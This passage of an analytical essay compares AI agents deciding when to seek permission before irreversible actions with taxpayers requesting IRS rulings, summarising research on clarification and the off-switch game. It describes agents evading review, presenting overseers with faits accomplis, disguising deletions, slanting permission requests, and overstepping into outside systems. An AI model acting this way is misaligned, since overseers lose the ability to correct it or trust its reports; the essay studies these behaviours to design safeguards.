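The second result is positive. It also assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. Roughly, the class cannot produce arbitrarily complicated patterns of answers. For some classes, the situations must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few awkward points. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach 0.

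The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor at random times and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. In each round, it picks a policy according to these weights. Before taking the action the policy proposes, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor took the same action, and if it finds none, it asks. In the storage clean-up, the agent would ask about the contracts folder if it had never seen the manager approve deleting anything similar, however confident it was.

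The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The number of questions grows as *T* raised to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent would ask in about 10 percent of a million rounds if one feature described each situation, and in about 72 percent if ten did. A folder of contracts surely has more than ten features that matter.

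The model also leaves out much of what makes asking difficult in a company. It counts questions but assigns no penalty for asking them and includes no delay in getting an answer. The agent only has to do nearly as well as its mentor, who may be imperfect, so a manager who would approve a disastrous deletion lowers the standard the agent has to meet. The mentor's policy is fixed, whereas a company may rewrite its retention policy. Finally, Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn to earn high rewards with few questions when its own irreversible actions shape the situations it faces later. An agent cleaning up files faces this problem because it has to finish the job and each deletion changes what is left.

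### Choosing a question by what it reveals

An agent that has decided to ask must still choose a question. One method is to choose the question with the highest *information gain*, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask such questions on behalf of a larger agent.

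Calculating the expected gain exactly would require considering every possible goal and every possible answer, so they used a simpler measure during training, when they knew the user's true goal. They checked how much probability the model gave to a written description of that goal before and after each question and answer. The reward was

*R* = (1/*n*) × [log *P*(goal | history, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | history)],

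where *n* is the length of the description in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. If the exchange makes the true goal look more likely, *R* is positive. If it only adds distraction, *R* can be negative. Asking nothing earns 0, so the model learns to stay silent when it has nothing useful to ask. The simulated user revealed information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because a more generous one would have let the model earn rewards with vague questions.

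Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, and the agents took only 0.3 more steps per task. A larger model without this training asked about twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate.

The reward needed to compare how likely the true goal looked before and after the exchange. In tests with one of the agents, success was 15.4 percent without questions and 17.8 percent with the trained model, but it fell to 12.8 percent when the researchers rewarded the model only for how likely the true goal looked afterward. As the researchers raised the limit on questions, average success rose from about 15 percent to just over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell.

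These gains are modest, and some were measured on very few tasks. There were 50 airline tasks, so the three-point improvement for that agent amounts to one or two more successes per run. The same agent succeeded only 18 percent of the time even when it had the user's full intent from the start, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information. The question-asking model also stepped in only after the agent had used a tool and seen the result, which works when the first step is to look up a booking but is too late when the first step is to delete a folder.

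Information gain also does not measure the stakes. If there is an 80 percent chance that the contracts folder is safe to delete, the manager's yes or no provides about 0.72 bits of information whether or not a backup exists. Yet the agent should ask only if there is no backup.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the assistant something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking when the user needs to arrive may settle the choice.

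Their method estimates directly whether asking a question would lead to a better result. During training, they run an agent several times from the same point in a task, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes letting it continue as normal. The difference between the average scores is the value of the question. A second model learns to predict this value for each question on a list. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. This is the comparison in the decision rule, except that the agent learns the value from experience instead of calculating it from *p*, *g*, *L* and *c*.

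Huang and colleagues also compared the two approaches by using each to choose which questions the agent would try out during training. Choosing by predicted value gave better average results than choosing by information gain in all six settings. Compared with no guidance, information gain helped in four settings but lowered success by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecom tasks. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

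The value of a question also changes as an agent improves, because a better agent may make more use of the answer or may manage well enough without it. When the researchers stopped updating the predictions while the agent kept learning, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

The method depends on running the same task repeatedly, with simulated users and a fixed list of possible questions. A company can't repeatedly delete its real contracts to test whether asking would have been better, so it would need a realistic copy of its storage system. It would also have to assign a realistic loss to each mistake in that copy. If deleting protected contracts counted the same as any other failed task, the agent would learn to ask too rarely.

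### How long an answer stays useful

An answer can be worth less if it arrives after the agent has built a lot of work on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing information from task instructions and supplying it later. The experiment used four models and 84 incomplete tasks from three collections, for more than 6,000 runs. The agents couldn't ask questions. A user message gave them the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the steps the model normally needed with full instructions.

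They started from a limit on how much a late answer can help. If *C* is the share of the agent's steps so far that depended on the missing information, a late answer can be worth at most (1 − *C*) times what it would have been worth at the start. They expected a missing goal to affect nearly every step, and a missing input, such as which data source to use, to affect only some.

The results below show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks from two of the collections. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

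| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

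In the tool tasks, learning the goal at the 10 percent mark was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30 percent, three-quarters of the benefit was gone. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The code repairs contradict this, since even information that arrived at 90 percent was clearly better than none. The difference may be because an agent can rewrite code but has little chance to start again in a short tool task. The third collection, simulated office work, provided little evidence either way because the agents usually failed even with full instructions.

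Each row in the table combines only 18 to 31 task-model pairs, so the small ups and downs are probably noise. The messages also carry no penalty for the agent, whereas a real question would interrupt someone.

The study suggests that an agent should check its goal within the first few steps. A question about permission can wait until just before the irreversible step, whenever that comes. The agent may not find the contracts folder until it is halfway through the clean-up, but the manager's answer is still as useful as it would have been at the start, because the agent hasn't deleted the folder yet. If the agent deletes the folder and there is no backup, the answer comes too late to save it. Asking much sooner could even be a mistake, since the agent wouldn't yet know what the folder contained.

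Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 office-work sessions in which the agents were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Waiting until 43 percent of the way through is late for a question about the goal. Newer models have since replaced these and may time their questions better.

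### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both touch on the trade-off between acting and holding back. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, warns against being helpful in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". Under the decision rule, an agent gives up *g* each time it holds back, so one that holds back whenever *p* is below 1 gives it up constantly.

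The constitution generally favors good judgment over fixed decision procedures because rules can fail in unforeseen situations. But it accepts that firm rules make sense when mistakes are "severe enough that predictability and evaluability become critical", or when there is reason to doubt the decision-maker's judgment. An agent with file access, for example, could use its judgment about old drafts but always ask before permanently deleting the only copy of anything.

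The document is stricter about human oversight. It says Claude should not undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop an action, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. Claude's estimate of *p* therefore doesn't matter once such a person has said stop. But this applies only after someone has given the instruction, and the records manager can't tell Claude to stop a deletion that nobody has mentioned.

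OpenAI puts more emphasis on limiting the damage. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI's model, when working as an agent on incomplete instructions, should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which OpenAI has since updated, lists ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, including "controlling side effects", "expressing uncertainty" and "staying within bounds".

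This amounts to reducing *L* so that the agent needs to ask less often. An agent following it might move the contracts to a holding area for 90 days instead of deleting them, and tell the user what it had done. The decision rule treats *L* as fixed, which is a weakness if the agent can do the same thing more safely.

None of these passages gives a number for how sure an agent should be before it acts. That leaves room for judgment, but two agents could follow the same text and treat the same folder differently.

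### If the agent misjudges its own chances

The decision rule depends on *p*, and agents may be bad at estimating it. Matsnev notes that AI agents tend to be overconfident. Better estimates are also hard to get from outside. Companies that use a commercial model usually can't see its internal probabilities, and running it many times at every step to see whether its answers agree is slow and expensive. In practice, *p* is often just the number the model outputs when asked how confident it is.

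The harm from overconfidence depends on how much the company loses if the deletion wasn't allowed. Suppose the true chance that it is allowed is 80 percent, but the agent puts it at 99.5 percent. Without a backup, the agent deletes the folder, for an expected loss of $320, when asking would have given an expected gain of $65. With a backup, deleting the folder is the right choice even at 80 percent. If the true chance were only 60 percent, deleting would be worth $40 and asking $45, so overconfidence would cost the company $5.

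An agent that can't trust its *p* should therefore start with *L*, especially whether it can undo the action, which is usually easier to judge than *p*. Whether the policy covers expired contracts is a matter of interpretation, but the agent can check whether a backup exists and test it by restoring one file. If there is no backup, it may be able to make one. In the example, copying the folder before deleting it is better than asking as long as the copy costs less than $5. If the manager makes many false approvals, a more expensive copy would still be worthwhile.

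Mirsky and colleagues also say that an agent's rules for acting, asking and handing back control must take reversibility into account, among other things. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) for learning reversibility automatically, in which an agent studies the order in which situations occur. If one situation comes before another but never after it, the agent infers that it can't return from the second to the first. The method has no formal guarantee of good results, and an agent has to see enough examples of an action before it can learn that the action is permanent.

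An agent can also be wrong about whether it can undo an action. A backup may expire before anyone notices the mistake, and people may read a wrongly published document before the agent deletes it. Some agents also misjudge the possible loss as badly as they misjudge their permission. The Claude models that broke into outside systems might well have concluded that nothing real was at stake even if they had considered reversibility, because their instructions described a simulation. Developers can reduce this risk by marking in advance which tools delete, send or publish things, and by requiring approval for those tools even when the agent thinks it is in a test.

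## Why those who could ask often do not

The decision rule treats the company's losses as the agent's own. A taxpayer deciding whether to ask the IRS for a ruling has interests that conflict with the government's, because a mistake in the taxpayer's favour costs only the government. Givati used this conflict to explain why taxpayers so rarely request rulings. An AI agent might have similar or quite different reasons for not asking, and the remedy depends on the reason.

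### Why so few taxpayers request rulings

Taxpayers seldom use letter rulings, even though tax law is often unclear and a ruling removes the doubt. In 2007 the IRS issued only 1,436 of them, down from 5,782 in 1981, while taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in the courts and 79,479 appeals within the IRS. Withdrawn requests aren't the main reason for the low number. From 2002 to 2006, the IRS received an average of 1,652 requests a year, and taxpayers withdrew about 320 of them.

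The comparison with appeals probably exaggerates the gap, since many appeals depend on disputed facts, which the IRS is often unwilling to rule on in advance. But even if only a tenth of the appeals concerned unclear law, that tenth would still outnumber the rulings by more than five to one.

Cost doesn't seem to fully explain the gap either. The IRS charged nothing for a ruling until 1987 and no more than $600 until 1990, yet it issued only 3,920 rulings in 1989. The fee then rose, in 2007 dollars, from about $4,000 in 1990 to $10,000 in 2007, while the number of rulings stayed roughly level from 1993 to 2006. Taxpayers usually pay for most of the legal research whether or not they ask for a ruling. A formal ruling can take six months or more, but the IRS often indicates the likely result much sooner. Givati concluded that cost was only part of the explanation. Today's standard fee of $43,700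 probably deters more taxpayers than the fees did then.

### What a taxpayer loses by asking

Givati gives five strategic reasons why taxpayers don't ask. The simplest is that asking guarantees an inspection. In 2007 the IRS audited only about 1 percent of individual returns and 1.2 percent of corporate ones, so a taxpayer who applied the favourable reading of an unclear law without asking would probably never have to defend it.

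Some large corporations can't count on avoiding an audit. In 2004 the IRS audited every large corporation in several industries, including heavy manufacturing. But auditors can miss a doubtful item in an enormous return, whereas a ruling request draws their attention to it.

Even a company that expects the auditors to find the item may prefer to have them examine it rather than the national office, which writes the rulings and has more expertise. The company gains from a less expert examiner because it can keep quiet about mistakes in its favour and appeal those that go against it.

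The IRS also has a reason to be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, because it publishes its rulings but keeps audit decisions private. Other taxpayers cite published rulings even though the rulings have no formal standing as precedent, so a generous one could reduce the tax on many similar deals.

The remaining reason is that going ahead without a ruling can strengthen the taxpayer's bargaining position. In Givati's example, a deal would earn $100,000 before tax, and the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, depending on how one reads the law. A court would choose the higher figure with 80 percent probability, so the expected tax in court is $68,000. The taxpayer could instead do another deal that would earn $40,000 after tax.

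Suppose the taxpayer asks, and the IRS rules that the tax is $80,000. Going ahead and fighting the ruling in court would leave an expected $32,000, so the taxpayer switches to the other deal and earns $40,000. If the taxpayer instead goes ahead without asking and an auditor later demands $80,000, it is too late to switch. Paying would leave $20,000 and going to court an expected $32,000, so the taxpayer goes to court.

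The IRS can foresee that the taxpayer won't sue over an adverse ruling but will sue over an adverse audit. The threat to sue is believable in the audit because the taxpayer has given up the chance to back out of the deal. If the taxpayer wins, the judgment will help others with similar deals. If the IRS is worried enough about this, it will accept $20,000 in the audit, and the taxpayer will keep $80,000.

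But going to court would bring the IRS an expected $48,000 more from this deal than accepting $20,000, and it would lose only one time in five. Ignoring legal costs and the benefits of winning, it should accept the $20,000 only if losing would cost it more than $240,000 in tax on later deals. Givati limits the argument to deals whose facts favour the taxpayer, where the IRS might prefer to wait for a better test case.

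The low audit rate has a larger effect on the same example. If the IRS ruled the way a court would, the taxpayer would have a 20 percent chance of keeping $80,000 and an 80 percent chance of switching to the $40,000 deal. Asking would be worth $48,000 before the fee. Going ahead without asking, with a 1 percent chance of being caught, is worth $79,520. Asking is better only if the chance of being caught is above two-thirds.

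### What a taxpayer gains by asking

Givati also gives two strategic reasons to ask. One is that a taxpayer who asks and follows the ruling avoids the risk of a penalty. But under the rules he described, this risk was already small when the law was unclear. Criminal and fraud penalties required intent. The 20 percent penalty for underpaying generally didn't apply if the taxpayer's reading had enough legal support, even if it had less than an even chance of winning in court. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice could also protect the taxpayer.

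Asking can also give the IRS a reason to rule favourably. Suppose the alternative deal in the example would bring in only $10,000 in tax. The IRS knows that an adverse ruling would make the taxpayer switch to that deal, so it can raise more by ruling favourably and collecting $20,000. This works only if the alternative would produce less tax and revenue influences how the IRS reads the law. Givati treats revenue as one of the agency's considerations, which seems plausible but is hard to verify.

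Taxpayers do ask for a ruling when a mistake would have severe consequences. In a spin-off, a company separates part of its business and gives the shares in that part to its own shareholders. If the spin-off fails to qualify as tax-free, the company and its shareholders both owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. Managers of private foundations can owe tax personally if they approve a prohibited deal or an investment that endangers the foundation's purpose. These two areas produced 123 of the 1,436 rulings in 2007, about one in twelve, so most taxpayers who asked must have had other reasons.

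### Which agents have the same reasons

Suppose an agent has a goal of its own, such as freeing as much storage as possible regardless of the retention policy. If the company reviews a random 1 percent of deletions but reads every question, asking about the contracts folder raises the chance of scrutiny from 1 to 100 percent, much as it does for a taxpayer. Logging every deletion wouldn't fully remove the advantage of not asking, because the folder would be one line among thousands.

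Such an agent would also prefer a less expert overseer. It might send a permission prompt to the user who wants a smaller bill instead of asking the records manager. It has less to gain from an overseer's mistakes than a taxpayer does, because it usually can't appeal a wrong refusal, though it may be able to ask someone else. It would also have reason to fear a general answer. If the manager refused to let it delete customer contracts, the company might apply that refusal to invoices and supplier contracts too.

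An agent can't take its company to court, so Givati's bargaining argument doesn't apply directly. But the agent can act first and present the overseer with the result. If other systems have started using the storage freed by deleting the contracts, restoring them may cause more trouble than accepting the deletion. The records manager, who could easily have refused beforehand, might now let the deletion stand.

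An agent that shares its overseer's aims would treat these as reasons to ask instead. Inspection may catch a mistake the agent missed, an expert is more likely to give the right answer, and a general answer prevents mistakes with other files. The agent would still consider the manager's time and the delay, but it would gain nothing by avoiding scrutiny.

Many current agents may fit neither description. An agent can fail to ask simply because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train models to complete tasks and please people, but don't penalise them for confidently solving the wrong problem. If an agent guesses a missing requirement correctly, most tests give it the same score as one that asked. And if nobody is available to answer during training, a question uses up a turn and earns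 no reward.

Trinh and colleagues gave four models tasks with several pieces of information missing and a tool for asking about them, and all four did far worse than with full information. In 45 percent of the failures that the study classed under alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This looks more like a habit of finishing tasks than an attempt to escape review, although behaviour alone can't settle this. Liu and colleagues found that knowing when to hold back was largely independent of skill at tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily lose the habit.

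### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent that shares a human's aims would let the human stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. *U* can be positive or negative, and the human knows it but the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth *U*
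- tell the human what it plans to do and wait
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human lets it go ahead only if *U* is at least zero. Waiting therefore keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero.

To find out how much the robot gains by waiting, one compares waiting with each alternative. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the losses from bad actions. Compared with switching off, it secures the gains from good ones. The robot's advantage over its next best option, written Δ, is the smaller of these amounts:

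Δ = min{Pr(*U* < 0) × average loss when *U* < 0, Pr(*U* > 0) × average gain when *U* > 0}

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

In the storage example, deleting the folder has an 80 percent chance of saving $100 and a 20 percent chance of being a mistake, which costs $2,000 without a backup and $50 with one. Without a backup, waiting avoids an expected loss of $400 and secures an expected gain of $80, so Δ is the smaller amount, $80. With a backup, the expected loss falls to $10, and so does Δ. The game has no charge for asking, so Δ is the most the agent should be willing to pay for an answer. At $15 a question, this limit leads to the same choices as the decision rule.

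A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the human might make a mistake, it does better by following its own judgment. The robot therefore has a reason to defer only if it is unsure what the human wants.

The human's choice must also depend on *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's decision with a lightning strike, which might also switch the robot off but is unrelated to whether the action was good. Waiting for a random event is never better than acting or switching off, whichever is better. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by waiting for a manager who clicks "allow" on everything.

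### When deferring stops paying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows where to go and the toddler can't judge its driving, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would make the trip more dangerous.

They analysed human error using a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. They also gave the robot a belief about *U* that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

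Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows an action worth *U*, and π′(*U*) measures how quickly that chance rises as the action gets better. E means the average over the robot's beliefs, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices respond strongly to the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the overrides were random. The robot does better by deferring when the first term is larger.

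*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the assumptions that beliefs are normally distributed and that human error follows this pattern as typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics. The formula still usefully illustrates how the agent's doubt and the human's reliability trade off.

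Overconfidence is harder to deal with, because an agent that is wrongly sure sees no reason to defer. Making it doubt everything isn't a good solution, because in simulations the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The agent may also have other ways to learn what the human wants. In the game, the human's decision is the only source of new information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide on its own. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a related objection, the "problem of fully updated deference". An agent that has learned everything it can about what people want has no further reason to defer, even if it has reached the wrong conclusion.

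The game also assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth. But a records manager may know less about the folder than the agent does. An agent that has found a reliable backup might expect the manager to refuse only because the manager doesn't know about it. If the agent shares the company's aims, it should tell the manager about the backup and still ask. This is why pre-clearance requires a statement of the facts.

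None of this gives an agent with its own goals a reason to ask. The result depends on the robot wanting what is best for the human, and the game doesn't cover how to build such a robot.

### Experiments that make agents ask

An agent whose training taught it to finish without asking may be easier to change. Rearranging the work is sometimes enough. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave agents bug reports with details removed. In one arrangement, a single agent repaired the code and decided when to ask. In another, a separate agent watched for missing information while the main agent repaired the code.

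With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent solved 61.2 percent of the tasks and the pair solved 69.4 percent. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that the same model solved 54.8 percent when it couldn't ask and 70.4 percent with full instructions. The pair therefore made up for nearly all of the drop caused by missing details. One possible reason is that the agent deciding whether to ask no longer had to finish the repair itself.

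The pair asked on 68.8 percent of the tasks, with about three questions each time. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it did almost as well as an agent that couldn't ask, so questions probably weren't needed there. Another model, Kimi K2.6, reached the same 69.4 percent overall but asked on 87 percent of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, so the arrangement evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will limit its questions.

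Other researchers have trained models to ask. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed or blurred details in exam questions and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to recover them. Another model played the user and graded the results. Before the last turn of a conversation, the trained model earned:

- −2.0 for giving a final answer
- −0.8 for a question that addressed none of the missing details
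- 0.8 for a question that addressed some of them
- 1.0 for a question that addressed all of them

On the last turn, the model earned 1.0 for a correct answer, −1.0 for a wrong one and −2.0 for still asking. Its accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33.2 to 61.5 percent. The model obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9 percent of the conversations that ended in an answer, up from 21.4 percent.

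Better questions may explain only part of the improvement in accuracy. The trained model's score also rose from 65.3 to 93.6 percent on complete medical questions, where it had no need to ask. The same grading model provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the trained model may have partly learned to suit that grader.

Trinh and colleagues used milder rewards to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Each question earned 0.3 if it addressed a real gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. The model also earned an end-of-task reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more gaps, a larger share of its questions were useful, and it completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software repairs, and vice versa. This is encouraging for pre-clearance because developers cannot train a model on every policy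 question in advance, but each field had only 30 test tasks.

### Whether rewards for asking produce needless questions

The size of the rewards in Zhao and colleagues' scheme helps explain why models can ask needless questions. The penalty is 0.8 for a question that is certain to be useless and 2.0 for answering early, so on that turn the model scores better by asking a useless question than by answering. The training conversations also started from questions with missing details or false claims, so the model had no practice with requests that were clear from the start.

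On a separate set of clear tasks, the original model always replied directly, while the trained model did so only 62.5 percent of the time. The evidence for this decline is thin, because every score on these tasks is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests there were only eight. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version to correct false claims, and it had a clearer problem. In 46.3 percent of conversations about such claims, it asked at least one unnecessary question after dealing with everything it needed to.

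Trinh and colleagues' scheme is less lopsided, but it still favours asking. Excluding the final reward, asking a question earns a positive reward on average if it has more than a 25 percent chance of addressing a real gap. That threshold may suit a coding assistant whose user is nearby, but it would be too low if each question took an hour of a records manager's time.

Rewarding the quality of questions can reduce their number. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details mattered most for software repairs and which questions a user could realistically answer. They then trained a small model to ask questions that did well on both counts. An agent assisted by this model solved 36.8 percent of tasks, the same share as one assisted by GPT-5, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. More questions often didn't help and sometimes made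 results worse, possibly because the answers added irrelevant material. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards each question for the information it gains, as Deng and colleagues did.

Another approach is to train a model with a target for the average number of questions it asks per task. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) did this with a small coding model in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, penalizing each question during training. After each batch of practice tasks, the penalty rose if the model had averaged more questions than the target and fell if it had averaged fewer, but never below zero.

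Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task, and its code passed an average of 69.0 percent of the tests. Two training runs with a target of 0.75 questions per task produced models that asked 0.72 and 0.78, and their pass rates were 5.8 and 7.1 percentage points higher. A target of 0.5 roughly halved the number of questions without a reliable change in accuracy. Targets of 0 and 0.25 made the model worse than it was before training, and targets above 1 brought no further improvement. Training also improved the model's coding, so better questions explain only part of the gain. Every task contained a defect, so the experiment couldn't test whether the model would avoid asking questions when nothing was missing.

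A strict limit is simpler but cruder. Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited eight models to one to three questions on customer-service tasks. This cut the burden on users by 36 to 73 percent, while the models kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Serious failures could still occur despite a good average. In the storage clean-up, an agent that has used up its questions on old drafts might have none left when it reaches the contracts folder. If a company sets a limit, it should exempt irreversible actions or tell the agent to hold back once it runs out of questions.

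### What penalty would make asking worthwhile

Penalties do little to encourage asking when the chance of being caught is low. In Givati's $100,000 example, where that chance is 1 percent, asking is the better choice only if the penalty for losing in court exceeds $3.9 million. The ordinary penalty, if it applied at all, would be 20 percent of the $60,000 in unpaid tax, or $12,000.

The same reasoning gives a penalty for an agent. Suppose its training gives it a reward worth *g* for deleting a folder, whether or not the deletion was allowed. A forbidden deletion costs the company *L*, and a reviewer catches it with probability *r*. For the agent to weigh the risk as the company would, the penalty for a forbidden deletion that the reviewer catches should be

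(*g* + *L*)/*r*.

This penalty takes back the reward the agent shouldn't have earned, charges it for the damage, and makes up for the deletions nobody catches. If the folder has no backup, the penalty is $2,100 when reviewers catch every mistake and $210,000 when they catch 1 percent. With a backup, the penalties are $150 and $15,000. Under these penalties, an agent that is 80 percent sure would ask about the folder without a backup and delete the one with a backup, as the company would want.

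A flat penalty for every deletion made without asking would work less well. When there is a backup, deleting the folder without asking is worth only $5 more to the company than asking, so a flat penalty above $5 would make the agent ask needlessly. The penalty should depend on the harm, which fits taxpayers' tendency to ask when a mistake would be severe.

Unlike the IRS, developers can check every attempt during training, using practice tasks with a known right answer, so *r* can be close to 1 and the penalty can stay modest. After release, a company can log every deletion and have software flag those without a backup. If this raised the chance of catching a forbidden deletion from 1 to 50 percent, the penalty in the example would fall from $210,000 to $4,200.

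Tax law's leniency towards reasonable readings would be a poor model for irreversible actions, though it seems fair to taxpayers who face a confusing law. An ambiguous action can reasonably be read as allowed, so the same leniency would excuse an agent for not asking in exactly the cases where it should. A company could accept the excuse for deletions it can undo and reject it for those it can't.

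A large penalty also gives an agent more reason to hide a mistake. It might split one deletion into many small ones or describe it as archiving, and if reviewers missed this during training, the penalty would teach it to do so again. Catching more mistakes is therefore safer than raising the penalty. The company should also check the irreversible deletions that agents make without asking at least as closely as the ones they ask about, so that an agent gains little by staying quiet.

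## How the wording of a question can slant the answer

When an agent asks the records manager about the contracts folder, it also writes the description the manager uses to decide. *Slanted asking* means wording a question so that the overseer is more likely to say yes than they would be with a full and neutral account of the same action. An agent can do this without lying, since a statement like "nobody has opened these files for six years" may be true and still give the manager the wrong idea.

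A slanted question can lead even a careful overseer to approve something forbidden. If a request leaves out what matters, a manager who reads every word of it can still approve so many forbidden deletions that asking is not worthwhile.

### Five ways to slant the question about the folder

- **Leaving out facts:** The agent asks to delete "412 unused files" and doesn't mention that they are customer contracts.
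- **Leading wording:** It mentions the contracts but calls them "dead paperwork" and asks the manager to "confirm" that they can go.
- **Splitting:** It asks whether it may move the folder to temporary storage, and later asks whether it may empty temporary storage.
- **Asking about variants:** It asks about deleting all the contracts, then only the oldest, then only those of small customers, until one version gets a yes.
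- **Asking again:** After a refusal, it rewords the request or takes it to another manager without mentioning the first answer.

Most of these can be innocent. Long jobs come in parts, a choice between deleting and archiving can help the manager, and new facts are a good reason to ask again. They become a problem when the manager doesn't know about the other parts, the other versions or the earlier refusal.

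### How the IRS guards against slant

The IRS guards against omissions by requiring complete facts and business reasons. A taxpayer who attaches contracts must still discuss, in the request itself, any material facts they contain. Under a similar rule, an agent that attached a list of 412 file names would have to write that the files are customer contracts. The reasons matter too, because a manager who learns that the deletion would save only $100 may decide it isn't worth the risk.

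The IRS allows leading wording. A taxpayer may argue for the answer it wants and summarise the facts it considers decisive, although the Associate office can rule on a fuller version of the facts. As a safeguard, the IRS encourages taxpayers to cite contrary authorities. In complex or novel cases, it can ask for these authorities or a statement that there are none, and it may refuse to rule if the taxpayer provides neither. The agent could do the equivalent by quoting the policy's protection of "customer records" and admitting that the policy makes no exception for expired contracts.

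The IRS limits splitting by ordinarily refusing to rule on only part of an integrated transaction. If one part falls in an area where the agency doesn't rule, it may still rule on the rest. A taxpayer can also request separate rulings on several issues in one transaction, but the IRS then notes in each ruling that the others exist or are pending. A company could easily do the same by having its approval software list, on every request, the other approvals granted or pending for the same job.

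The IRS rule against alternative plans and hypothetical situations stops a taxpayer from submitting five versions of a deal and picking the one that passes. A company should probably be less strict, because a manager may want to choose between deletion and archiving. Offering that choice carries little danger if the agent puts every version in the same request.

A taxpayer requesting a ruling must tell the IRS about past rulings on the same or a similar issue, requests that ended without a ruling, requests still pending, and even preliminary meetings. The duty extends to related parties and predecessors, so a company can't quietly have a subsidiary try again. It's also hard to try another office, because the agency's field directors, who issue letters on settled questions, won't do so if the taxpayer has sent a similar inquiry to an Associate office. Withdrawing a request after bad news usually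 doesn't hide it, because of the memorandum that goes to the examining officials.

Related parties and predecessors are an even bigger problem with agents, because a company may run many copies of one agent, and a new session may not remember a refusal that an earlier session received. An honest agent could then wrongly state that nobody has asked before. The company therefore needs to keep the record of requests outside the agent, in software that automatically attaches earlier refusals and withdrawn requests to each new request.

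The declaration under penalties of perjury backs up all these duties. A taxpayer's lawyer can't sign it, nor can a company officer whose only job is to obtain rulings, and any later change to the request needs a new declaration. Examiners also check the facts later, and a taxpayer can lose its ruling as a result. The threat of prosecution doesn't apply to an agent, but the later check carries over better, because the agent's company can compare the request with the folder and with the log of what the agent did.

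### When a sceptical reader can force out the facts

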